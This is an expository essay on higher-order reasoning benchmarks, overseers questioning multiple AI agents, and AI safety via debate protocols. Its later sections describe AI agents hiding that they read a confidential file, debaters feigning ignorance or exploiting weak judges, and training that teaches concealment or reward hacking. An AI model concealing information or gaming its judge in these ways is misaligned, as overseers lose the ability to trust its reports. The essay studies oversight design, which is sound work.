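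One of the published partial-view puzzles takes only a few steps to solve. The children are numbered 0 to 9, and the model plays child 0. The father says that at least eight of them are muddy, so at most two are clean. Child 0 sees that child 9 is clean and that 2, 3, 4, 5 and 7 are muddy, but can't see 1, 6 or 8. In round one, only the four children who can see their own foreheads say they know whether they are muddy. In round two, child 2 says so too. Child 0 has to answer in round three.

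Child 2 can see everyone except 0, 3, 9 and itself. If all the foreheads it saw had been muddy, it couldn't have ruled out being the only clean child, because everyone would have given the same answers in round one. So it must have seen a clean forehead, which can't be child 0's or child 9's because it can't see either of them. The two clean children are therefore child 9 and a child that child 2 can see, so child 0 is muddy.

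This is difficult because child 0 has to interpret child 2's answer using what child 2 can see, and the other children's answers may mean something different. The number of possible arrangements doesn't explain the difficulty, since only 56 have at most two clean children, compared with 1,023 when the father says that at least one child is muddy.

A model can avoid all of this in the full-view puzzles. The muddy children always find out together, one round before the clean ones. Because Gabay and colleagues asked only about the round in which the answer first becomes available, a model can get all 100 puzzles right by saying "no" if anybody has already said that they know and "yes" if nobody has. This rule gives the wrong answer in the partial-view example.

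### Pattern matching or a harder puzzle?

Gabay and colleagues think the models mostly rely on what they call pattern-based reasoning, in which a model recognises a puzzle as a variant of one it has seen and reuses that puzzle's solution. Memorising the exact puzzle is the extreme case. The researchers point out that eliminating possible worlds in the same way solves both kinds of puzzle, yet the models' scores fell sharply when reusing a familiar solution no longer worked.

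But an agent that actually eliminated worlds would probably also do worse on the partial-view puzzles, because it would have more to keep track of. Gabay and colleagues accept that these puzzles are inherently more complex. The two kinds of puzzle differ in both familiarity and difficulty, so we can't tell from the scores alone which difference caused the fall.

The differences between stories are better evidence. Each partial-view puzzle has the same logic in all seven stories, so a model that worked only from the logic should score about the same on all of them. GPT-5 scored 0.34 on the familiar stories and 0.56 on the new ones. Its memory of the classic puzzles may have misled it, much as GPT-4 kept returning to May and June. GPT-5-nano did better on the familiar stories, scoring 0.28 on them and 0.08 on the new ones. The story clearly affected both models, but it made less difference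 to Gemini 2.5 Pro and very little to Qwen 3, whose low scores could reflect the difficulty of the task.

*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) gives some further support to the pattern-matching view. It found that making a reasoning task easier doesn't necessarily improve a model's performance, which would be surprising if difficulty were the only problem.

A clearer test would sort partial-view puzzles by how many steps they need. If difficulty explains the low scores, scores should fall gradually as the number of steps increases. If models depend on the shortcut, they should fail even the shortest puzzles.

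An overseer has reason to be cautious whichever explanation is right. Agents in a company have usually read different logs and files, with irregular overlaps, so their situation is much more like the partial-view puzzles than the classic ones.

### How people do on the same kind of puzzle

People find these deductions hard too. Minculescu, Top and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Do People Perform on Novel Logic Puzzles*, gave university students eight puzzles modelled on Cheryl's Birthday, two at each of four orders. In each puzzle, Albert knows one property of the answer, such as the month, and Bernard knows the other. The students had pen and paper and up to 45 minutes. The table shows the results for the 42 students who finished.

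| Order | What the speakers say | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| First | Bernard: "I know." | 82.1% |
| Second | Albert: "I don't know." Bernard: "Now I know." | 51.2% |
| Third | Albert: "I know that you don't know." Bernard: "Now I know." | 34.5% |
| Fourth | Bernard: "I know that you know that I don't know." Albert: "Now I know." | 2.4% |

The students got two of the 84 fourth-order puzzles right (2.4%), which is worse than the 8.3% expected from random guessing. Their average time per puzzle rose from about 130 seconds at first order to about 260 at fourth.

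These results don't prove that people can't handle four levels of knowledge. Minculescu and colleagues note that the higher-order puzzles also have more complicated dialogue and need more steps, which puts more strain on working memory.

Familiarity seems to help people as well as models. Five of the 49 participating students had seen Cheryl's Birthday or a similar puzzle before, and they answered correctly significantly more often than the others. Someone who has learned how such a puzzle works can reuse the method, and few people would deny that this is reasoning. Reuse becomes a problem when a person or model applies the method where it doesn't fit.

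Minculescu and colleagues suggest giving their puzzles to language models but didn't do so. Human results vary so much that it is hard to say how models compare with people without such a test. The two researchers who tried the *MindGames* puzzles averaged 94%, while these students averaged about 43% on their eight puzzles.

### Following beliefs through a story

In other tests, the model reads a story in which people come and go while objects move, and nobody makes a revealing statement. The model then says where one character thinks another believes an object is. An overseer needs this skill to interpret an agent's "I don't know", because it must first work out what the agent has seen.

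*HI-TOM* (2023) introduced a set of such questions, up to fourth order, and used it to challenge claims that language models had a genuine theory of mind. *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (Street, Siy and colleagues, 2024) reached a more favourable conclusion with a handwritten test, on which GPT-4 did about as well as adults overall and better than them on sixth-order questions.

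*Mind the Perspective* (Lei, Hu and colleagues, June 2026) tested newer models on 400 questions from *HI-TOM*. When GPT-5.4 reasoned step by step, it scored 89% on first-order questions, 60% on second-order and 71% on fourth-order. Gemini 3 Flash scored 84% on fourth-order questions.

Oddly, GPT-5.4 did better on fourth-order questions than on second-order ones. One possible explanation, from *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026), is that many fourth-order questions don't require fourth-order reasoning.

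Suppose Amy and Ben are both in the kitchen when somebody moves a cake from the fridge to the cupboard. Where does Amy think Ben thinks the cake is? The question has two levels, but the move determines both where Amy thinks the cake is and where she thinks Ben thinks it is. Now suppose Ben leaves before the cake is moved, and Amy knows he has left. Amy thinks the cake is in the cupboard because she saw it move, but she thinks Ben thinks it is in the fridge because that is where they last saw it together. Her two beliefs now depend on different events.

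You et al. start with the outermost person and add one level at a time, finding the latest event that determines the belief at each level. They call the number of different events the question's effective order. A question tests its full order only if every level depends on a different event.

They checked the hardest questions in three older tests and found that most lacked full effective order. Only 36.2% of the second-order questions in ToMi had it, along with 6.6% of those in ExploreToM and three of the 120 fourth-order questions in HI-TOM. Of those 120, 89 had an effective order of one or two. In 85% of the 120, the right answer was also the object's real location or the answer to a question with fewer levels, so a model could lose track of some of the characters and still be right.

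You et al. (October 2026) then wrote 1,000 questions with full effective order and gave them to four models, which had to answer directly.

| Model | First order | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 92.0% | 62.0% | 58.5% | 32.5% | 36.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.5% | 33.0% | 42.5% | 16.0% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.5% | 34.5% | 41.0% | 17.0% | 16.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60.0% | 49.0% | 32.5% | 14.5% | 14.0% |

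The small rise at fifth order for GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 may come from how the researchers built the stories. The deepest belief always depends on one of the earliest events, so a model that names an early location is more likely to be right.

When models went wrong, they often gave the answer to a question with fewer levels. People do something similar. In a small pilot study, participants got 41.7% of fourth-order questions right when simpler reasoning could lead to the answer, but only 6.7% when it couldn't. The participants did worse than the models on the harder questions, but they weren't allowed to reread the story. Apart from GPT-6 Sol, the four models did badly on fourth-order questions whether or not simpler reasoning could lead to the answer.

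These results cast doubt on older scores, including high ones. You et al. didn't check the test on which GPT-4 beat adults, but they cite Street et al. as an example of counting levels from the wording of the question.

### Writing down who saw what

Models do much better when they record each character's view explicitly. Lei and colleagues had the model turn a story into a list of facts and events. For the question about Amy and Ben, the model first removes everything Amy couldn't observe, and fills the gaps by assuming her beliefs stay the same until she sees something new. It then repeats both steps for Ben, starting from Amy's version of the story. Whatever is true at the end of the resulting story is what Amy thinks Ben thinks.

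With this method, GPT-5.4 answered all 400 *HI-TOM* questions correctly, up from 77.75% with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, but it used about eleven times as much text per question. Its score fell to 93% when it kept only a list of the events each character observed, so writing down the facts after each event accounted for about a third of the improvement. Its score stayed at 100% when the model updated the facts itself instead of using fixed rules.

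You and colleagues hand more of the work to a fixed program. The model reads the story once and records each event, including who saw it and who knew that they had seen it. The program then finds the latest event that determines each level of the belief. On the fourth-order questions in story form, this raised GPT-6 Sol's score from 42% with step-by-step reasoning to 76%. At fifth order, the score rose from 44% to 90%.

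The program applies its rules to the records without error, so its wrong answers usually come from errors in the records. Model checkers for Sum and Product have the same weakness. With this method, GPT-6 Sol still missed 30% of the second-order questions, and a prompting-based method did better on those.

The gains may also be smaller on other questions, because You et al. designed theirs around the same kind of record that their program uses. On *HI-TOM*, which they didn't design, the program raised GPT-6 Sol's score only from 80.3% to 82.4%, but it raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's from 62.5% to 87.6%.

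You and colleagues also retested the method of Lei and colleagues on *HI-TOM* and got 79.2% with GPT-6 Sol, compared with the perfect score that Lei and colleagues reported for GPT-5.4. The different models, the different selections of questions and the changes that You and colleagues made to the prompts could each have contributed to the gap, as could the inconsistencies they found in the test's answer key.

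Both methods track beliefs that come from seeing or hearing about events. Neither group tested whether a model could use such records to learn something from "I don't know". Gabay and colleagues didn't let models use tools on their puzzles, and leave that to future work. The partial-view puzzles would suit tool use, because the prompt already specifies who can see whom and a short program can do the remaining reasoning.

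### Allowing for a partner's ignorance

*Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, July 2026) tested whether language models can act on what somebody else doesn't know, which is different from answering questions about a story. It used a game in which two players, each run by a language model, try to choose the same word from a list of four without communicating. Each player has a profession. One word suits the first player's profession, one suits the second player's, one has a weaker connection to both, and one is a common word unrelated to either.

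Suppose the players are a chef and a chemist, and the words are "oven", "test tube", "salt" and "house". The best choice depends on what the players know about each other.

| What the players know | Best choice for both |
|---|---|
| Both know the other's profession | "salt" |
| Only the chef knows the other's profession | "test tube" |
| Neither knows the other's profession | "house" |

In the middle row, the chemist doesn't know that the other player is a chef, so has no reason to choose "oven" or "salt". The chef has to realise this and choose the chemist's word, and the chemist has to expect the chef to do so. Both players know which of the three situations they are in.

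Rocca and colleagues ran 90 games with each of 14 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro almost always chose the best word when at least one player knew the other's profession. When neither did, even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled unless instructed to think about what its partner knew. Most of the other models were much smaller, and they found the best word in only about 20% to 30% of games when just one player knew the other's profession.

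Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote the ten scenarios, so its associations between words and professions may have given it an advantage. It was the only model of its class tested, so the results are weak evidence of how other leading models would do.

When only one player knew the other's profession, weaker models in that player's role often chose their own word or the shared one, as if their partner had the same information. Telling these models to reason about their partner's knowledge often didn't help, because their reasoning contradicted what the instructions said about who knew what.

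A model that made this mistake with the two access keys would assume that the agent had heard about the alarm because the model itself had. It could then wrongly conclude that the payroll key had leaked.

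## How should an overseer question agents, and what changes in a debate?

An overseer can often choose which agents answer, in what order, and who hears the answers. These choices can determine whether the overseer ever works out the facts, even when every agent is honest and reasons perfectly.

In the earlier example of the three children, Alice and Bob are muddy, Carol is clean, and their father has said that at least one of them is muddy. When all three answered at the same time, the overseer on the telephone needed two rounds to narrow the possible worlds to one. This time the father asks them one by one, and each child hears the earlier answers.

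| Speaker | Answer | Worlds ruled out | Worlds left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Father | "At least one of you is muddy" | nobody muddy | 7 |
| Alice | "I don't know" | only Alice | 6 |
| Bob | "I know" | all four in which Carol is muddy | 2 |
| Carol | "I know" | none | 2 |
| Alice again | "I don't know" | none | 2 |

Alice would have known whether she was muddy only if she had seen two clean foreheads, so her answer rules out "only Alice". Bob sees mud on Alice and none on Carol, so he now knows that he is muddy. He would also have known if he were the only muddy child, but not if Carol were muddy. His answer therefore leaves "only Bob" and "Alice and Bob" as the possibilities.

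Carol is clean in both of these worlds, so she knows she is clean. Alice can't tell the two worlds apart, because they differ only in whether her own forehead is clean. Further rounds won't help her or the overseer, since every child would give the same answers in either world.

Other orders can be worse. If Carol answers before the second muddy child does, four worlds remain, and the overseer learns only that the last child to speak is muddy. In general, the first child to say "I know" is the last muddy child in the queue. The overseer learns that everybody after that child is clean, but learns nothing about anybody before. With ten children, if the last muddy one stands eighth, 128 worlds remain, whereas simultaneous answers would have left only one.

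In the first example, the father can recover the lost information by asking Bob, "Did you know before Alice answered?" If Bob were the only muddy child, he would have known at once. He says he didn't, so Alice and the overseer both learn that she is muddy.

The same distinction matters in a written record. He and colleagues tested their conversation checker on this puzzle, with Alice and Bob muddy. Their transcript lists the three first-round answers as separate turns, but they rule out the same worlds as simultaneous answers would. If each child had heard the earlier answers, Bob could not honestly have said "I don't know", and three such answers in a row would have left no possible world. A transcript should therefore record what each speaker had heard before answering.

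### Choosing how agents answer

Suppose the overseer questions the three children in separate rooms after their father has spoken to all of them. If all three answer "I don't know", four possible worlds remain. The overseer learns nothing by asking again, because no child has heard anything new.

Separate questioning does stop mistakes from spreading. In one of van Ditmarsch's variations, with the same two children muddy, Alice wrongly claims in the first round to know that she is muddy. Bob believes her and honestly but mistakenly says he is clean. In a separate room, he would have kept saying "I don't know." Carol isn't fooled, because she sees mud on Bob and so knows that Alice couldn't have worked it out.

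The overseer could also collect written answers separately and then read them out together. This gives the agents the same information as simultaneous answers and lets the overseer hold back an answer it distrusts. But it takes as many rounds as there are muddy children, and the overseer must remember which answers it held back.

A fixed set of answers would make replies easier to interpret, especially if it separated "I don't know" from "I won't say". In the earlier example of the confidential file, if half the agents that had read it said "I don't know" to hide the fact, there was a 12.1% chance that an agent giving that answer had read the file. If those agents chose "I won't say" instead, the chance would fall to 1.3%.

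If only readers choose "I won't say", choosing it gives them away, as it did for agents that admitted having a security report. The menu therefore works best with agents that will refuse to answer but won't lie.

It also helps to make agents state their certainty every time, because people take a missing warning as a sign that the agent is right. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) measured how often people accepted an AI's wrong turns in a joint task. Adding hedges to exactly those turns reduced acceptance from 59% to 34%, with no significant change for correct turns. Hedges based on an estimate of the AI's own uncertainty missed some errors, and acceptance of those errors rose from 56% to 62%.

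The overseer's record of what each agent has seen should include the overseer's own actions. Van Ditmarsch describes a father who empties a bucket of water over Alice before asking his question. She then knows that she is clean, whatever she sees on the others, so Bob learns nothing about his own forehead from her "I know" and never finds out that he is muddy. An overseer that gives one agent the answer before questioning it loses information in the same way.

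Finally, the overseer can ask agents what others could know. Carol can expose Alice's false claim if asked whether Alice could have known. One answer to such a question can rule out many possibilities, as Albert's remark about Bernard did, so a mistaken answer can do more damage. Language models still make many mistakes in this kind of reasoning, so the overseer should check their answers against its own record where it can.

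### A program that keeps track of a conversation

The checker built by He and colleagues keeps such a record. A language model reads each remark and sorts it into one or more of eight types, such as an observation, a hypothesis or a retraction. A conventional program then updates a map of which claims depend on which others, and marks whether each claim still stands. Before the system accepts a new statement, the program follows the links back from it. The statement is "grounded" if every claim in the chain still stands.

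In one of their scenarios, a software team chooses a shared-editing tool partly because nobody has confirmed a plan for documents that people would edit for months. If someone later confirms the plan, the program flags the choice for review but does not flag an unrelated decision about access control.

The researchers tested whether this record helped five older language models answer questions. GPT-4o was the strongest of the five. In one test, they changed a set of facts seven times and asked the models after each change whether a conclusion still followed.

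| GPT-4o's source of information | All seven answers right |
|---|---|
| The full text | 16% |
| Passages found by ordinary search | 24% |
| The program's record | 35% |

A second test asked for the current values of facts that had changed. On simple questions, the models' accuracy rose from 46–95% with ordinary search to 94–98% with the record. On questions that required several linked facts, it rose from 4–13% to 64–74%.

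The advantage was much smaller in long, open-ended conversations. When someone had later revised a relevant claim, the system scored 0.249 and ordinary search scored 0.202. Without such a revision, the system scored slightly lower than ordinary search, 0.347 to 0.353.

These tests measure whether an answer follows from what people said earlier, not whether the system can discover a fact that nobody stated. The program assumes that observations are sincere, so a lie can be recorded as an observation and support conclusions that count as grounded. It also makes limited use of what people say they don't know. When an engineer in the editing scenario says she doesn't know whether one tool works with the team's editor, the program records this as a point against the tool, without considering what she would have known if the facts were different.

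An overseer could combine the two approaches by having the program supply the history of what each agent had heard and a model checker work out what each "I don't know" implies. The language model that sorts the remarks would still make errors. In one 13-turn scenario, the best model tested for this job scored 0.91 out of 1 on a measure of accuracy, and a small model scored 0.59.

### Two AIs before a judge

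Debaters have a stake in what the overseer concludes, while an agent that is only being questioned may not. In a debate, two AIs argue over a question before a judge, usually a person or a weaker model, who decides which of them is right. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to supervise systems whose work is too complex to check directly.

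The debaters break their disagreement into smaller and smaller claims until the judge can check one. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large software change. One debater defends the change and the other claims that a particular function returns the wrong value. After a few exchanges, they disagree only about which version of a library is installed, and the judge can look that up.

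Irving and colleagues assumed the debaters had unlimited computing power. In 2020 Beth Barnes described what can go wrong without it. Suppose a number is the product of two enormous primes, and a dishonest debater says the number is prime. The debater divides the range of possible factors into intervals and claims, for each interval, that it contains no factor. Both debaters can quickly test whether the number is prime, so they know at least one of these claims is false. But to identify a false claim they would have to find a factor, which may take more computing power than either has.

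The honest debater knows there is a mistake but doesn't know where. Under the original rules, it must choose an interval to challenge, and it will probably lose by choosing one where the claim is true.

### Making honest ignorance a winning move

Brown-Cohen and colleagues changed the rules so that the honest debater can win without locating the mistake. One debater, the prover, divides its claim into sub-claims, and the other, the estimator, states a probability for each. The prover then picks a sub-claim and says whether its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that sub-claim. In the last round, the judge checks the remaining claim directly. The prover earns a reward only if it named the right direction, and the reward is proportional to the estimator's error.

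Suppose the prover offers ten sub-claims, one of them false, and neither side can tell which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. The prover will most likely pick a true one, for which the estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If the prover hides the flaw the same way in the next round, the error shrinks to about one point. The prover therefore gains very little by hiding the flaw.

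The paper proves that an honest estimator can do well on average against a dishonest prover, even if the sub-claims are too hard for either to settle. The current proof, from July 2026, corrects an error in an earlier version. The estimator needs more computing power than the prover, and the bound on how much more grows steeply with the number of sub-claims. For ten sub-claims, the bound includes a factor of about a billion, so the guarantee is practical only when each claim has few sub-claims.

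The honest prover also has a guarantee, but only for arguments that aren't too sensitive to errors in their parts. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a claim that holds if most of the published papers on a subject correctly support it. Suppose there are 99 papers. If the first debater says that 66 support the claim, at least 17 of those must be wrong for the claim to fail, so a second debater who checks one of the 66 at random has about a one in four chance of catching a false sub-claim. If the first debater says that only 50 support it, one wrong paper is enough to overturn the majority, and a random check has only a 2% chance of finding it.

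In Li and colleagues' protocol, the second debater can win by showing that an argument is too sensitive to small errors. Otherwise, it picks a sub-claim to debate next. If an argument has three levels and each check has a one in four chance of following an error down a level, one debate has a 1 in 64 chance of finding a false claim. About 190 debates would give a 95% chance of catching it. Checking every branch would take nearly a million checks if each claim had 99 sub-claims.

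This protocol also gives stronger guarantees than prover-estimator debate. Honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, and this holds for every question. In prover-estimator debate, the guarantee holds only on average over many questions, and the estimator's winning strategy depends on the prover's.

Both protocols can reject a true claim if no available argument for it is robust enough. If the first debater loses, the judge learns that it failed to give a robust argument, which is evidence against the claim but not proof that it is false.

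### What experiments with judges have found

The theorems treat the judge as reliable on small questions. Experiments test what happens when people or weaker models read an actual debate.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people. Judges chose between two statements about a scientific or technological development, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI argued for one of the statements, accuracy changed little, from 51.3% to 48.8%.

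The debaters wrote each round's speeches at the same time, and the researchers also swapped the order in which the two sides appeared, because earlier work had found that judges can favour whoever speaks second. The order of answers can therefore mislead a judge.

Debate had mixed results with AI judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant.

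*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) helps explain why results vary so much. In its version of debate, one model proposes a solution to a coding or logic problem, and a critic is free to agree or disagree with it. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is correct. The table shows how much the judge's score (macro F1) improved over a baseline with only the proposer.

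| Proposer and critic | Judge | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | +15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points |

In the first three pairs, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's objections for itself. In the other two, the critic had no clear advantage, and the judge checked much less after seeing a critique, treating the critic's opinion as testimony. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule. Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, so a single independent critique gave most of the benefit.

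An overseer also has to decide how much weight to give a judge's stated confidence. Carro and colleagues found that highly confident judgments after a debate were more reliable. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that judges were overconfident, but that their confidence matched their accuracy better after a debate than after hearing from one adviser.

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) found less encouraging results in debates that exploited judges' biases. Judges who rated their confidence at 6 or 7, the highest levels, were right less than half the time. Each extra point of confidence raised the odds of choosing the side the bias favoured by about 19%, although that trend was weak. Knowing about the particular bias didn't protect them. A judge's confidence may therefore be useful after an ordinary debate but misleading after a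 manipulative one, and the judge may not be able to tell the two apart.

### Reading a concession or a silence

These experiments measured verdicts but didn't separately test what a judge should conclude from a concession, a silence or a claim about the opponent's knowledge. The following points are therefore inferences from the earlier sections.

A concession is strong evidence for the conceded point if it hurts the debater's case and the debater would rarely concede a false point. It is weaker evidence if giving up a minor point makes the rest of the case more believable. What a judge can infer also depends on the debate's rules. Carro and colleagues told their debaters to argue consistently for their assigned side, so a judge could infer very little from the absence of concessions.

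Elasky and colleagues' critic could agree, which amounts to staying silent about any flaw. Suppose half of all solutions are wrong, and a critic objects to 70% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones. When this critic agrees, the chance that the solution is wrong falls to 25%.

Silence can be more revealing in a debate than in ordinary questioning, because the judge knows what each side wants. If both debaters have read a document and can prove what it says, the side it helps has a reason to present it. If neither presents it, the document probably doesn't help either side much. This inference fails if the debaters may not have read the document or if they ran out of space. It also fails for hidden mistakes like those Barnes described, because an honest debater may know nothing specific to point out when it can't find the flaw.

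"My opponent cannot know that" is a second-order statement, and judges could easily mistake it for a rebuttal. Suppose one debater says that the payroll key leaked, and the other replies that the first debater can't know this because it never opened the payroll log. The key may still have leaked, and the first debater may have worked that out without the log, as the overseer did in the first example from another agent's "I can't tell."

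The judge can still learn from the choice of reply, because a debater that could prove the payroll key was safe would normally do so. The second debater attacked its opponent's evidence instead, which suggests that it has no such proof.

### When debaters gain by feigning ignorance

A debater may pretend not to know something if admitting it would help the opponent. Whether this benefits the debater depends on what the opponent knows.

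Suppose that in the last round of a prover-estimator debate, the estimator is privately certain that a claim is true. If it says 99%, a prover who also knows the answer can gain only 0.01 by replying "too low". If it feigns ignorance and says 50%, that prover gains 0.5. But a prover who doesn't know the answer will name the right direction only half the time and gain nothing on average, so feigning ignorance hurts the estimator only when the prover knows the answer.

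An estimator can also spread false doubt over a long argument. Suppose a conclusion needs ten steps, all of which are true. The estimator claims that exactly one is false but that it doesn't know which, so it gives each step a 90% chance of being right and the conclusion a 0% chance. The prover can show that the estimate is off by only ten percentage points on any one step. An honest estimator would give the same numbers if the argument did contain a flaw that nobody could find.

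| Argument | Smallest doubt about each supporting sub-claim that could sink it |
|---|---|
| 50 of 99 papers must support the claim, and exactly 50 do | 2 points |
| All ten steps must be right | 10 points |
| 50 of 99 papers must support the claim, and 66 do | 26 points |

In prover-estimator debate, rewards grow each round to make up for small errors like these, but only up to a limit the designers set. Beyond that limit, the protocol can't distinguish false doubt from honest doubt, and it rejects the argument in both cases. Requiring robust arguments makes it harder to feign ignorance, because the debater has to exaggerate its doubts much more, and a knowledgeable opponent can then exploit the exaggeration.

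### Penalties that teach agents to say less

A scoring rule can unintentionally discourage candour. In *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains*, Giovannelli and Kent (2026) built a debate system in which each agent keeps a structured list of its claims, how strongly it holds them and what it is uncertain about. Each agent tries to maximise the strength of its overall position, which by default is the average strength of its claims multiplied by n/(n + 1), where n is the number of claims.

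If an agent makes four claims, each at a strength of 0.8, its position scores 0.64. Adding a fifth claim that it honestly rates at 0.5 lowers the score to about 0.62. In this case, disclosing any new claim that the agent rates below 0.64 lowers its score. Overstating a claim's strength could raise the score, but the system counters this by letting opponents attack inflated claims. It has no such check on claims that an agent leaves out.

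Training could make this pressure much stronger. Carro and colleagues cite Wells and colleagues (2026), who found that training with a weaker AI judge made debaters more accurate at mathematics but also taught them to exploit the judge. They also cite Kenton and colleagues (2026), who found that debate training reduced reward hacking, meaning scoring well without doing the task as intended, compared with a standard method of training on AI feedback. In both cases, the models adapted to what their training rewarded. This suggests that they would also adapt to penalties for being candid, though neither study showed this.

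Suppose an overseer asks agents whether they have read a confidential file. It deducts one point from an agent that admits reading the file, and five from an agent it catches hiding this. If it catches one in ten of the agents that hide it, those agents lose half a point on average, while agents that admit it lose one, so training on these scores favours concealment. The overseer could reverse this by catching more than one in five, deducting more than ten points when it catches concealment, or deducting less than half a point for an admission.

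If the overseer does none of these, its questions lose their value, because its training teaches agents that have read the file to conceal that they have. Once all of them do so, "I don't know" no longer makes it less likely that an agent has read the file.

The same can happen when an agent never admits anything outright. The agent that said "I can't tell" about the mail key revealed that the payroll key had leaked. If the overseer then penalises that agent for the leak, training may teach it to guess an answer next time. The overseer could instead use what it learns to replace the leaked key, and penalise only concealment that it can establish from other evidence. But an agent responsible for a leak could then escape any penalty by being candid about it.
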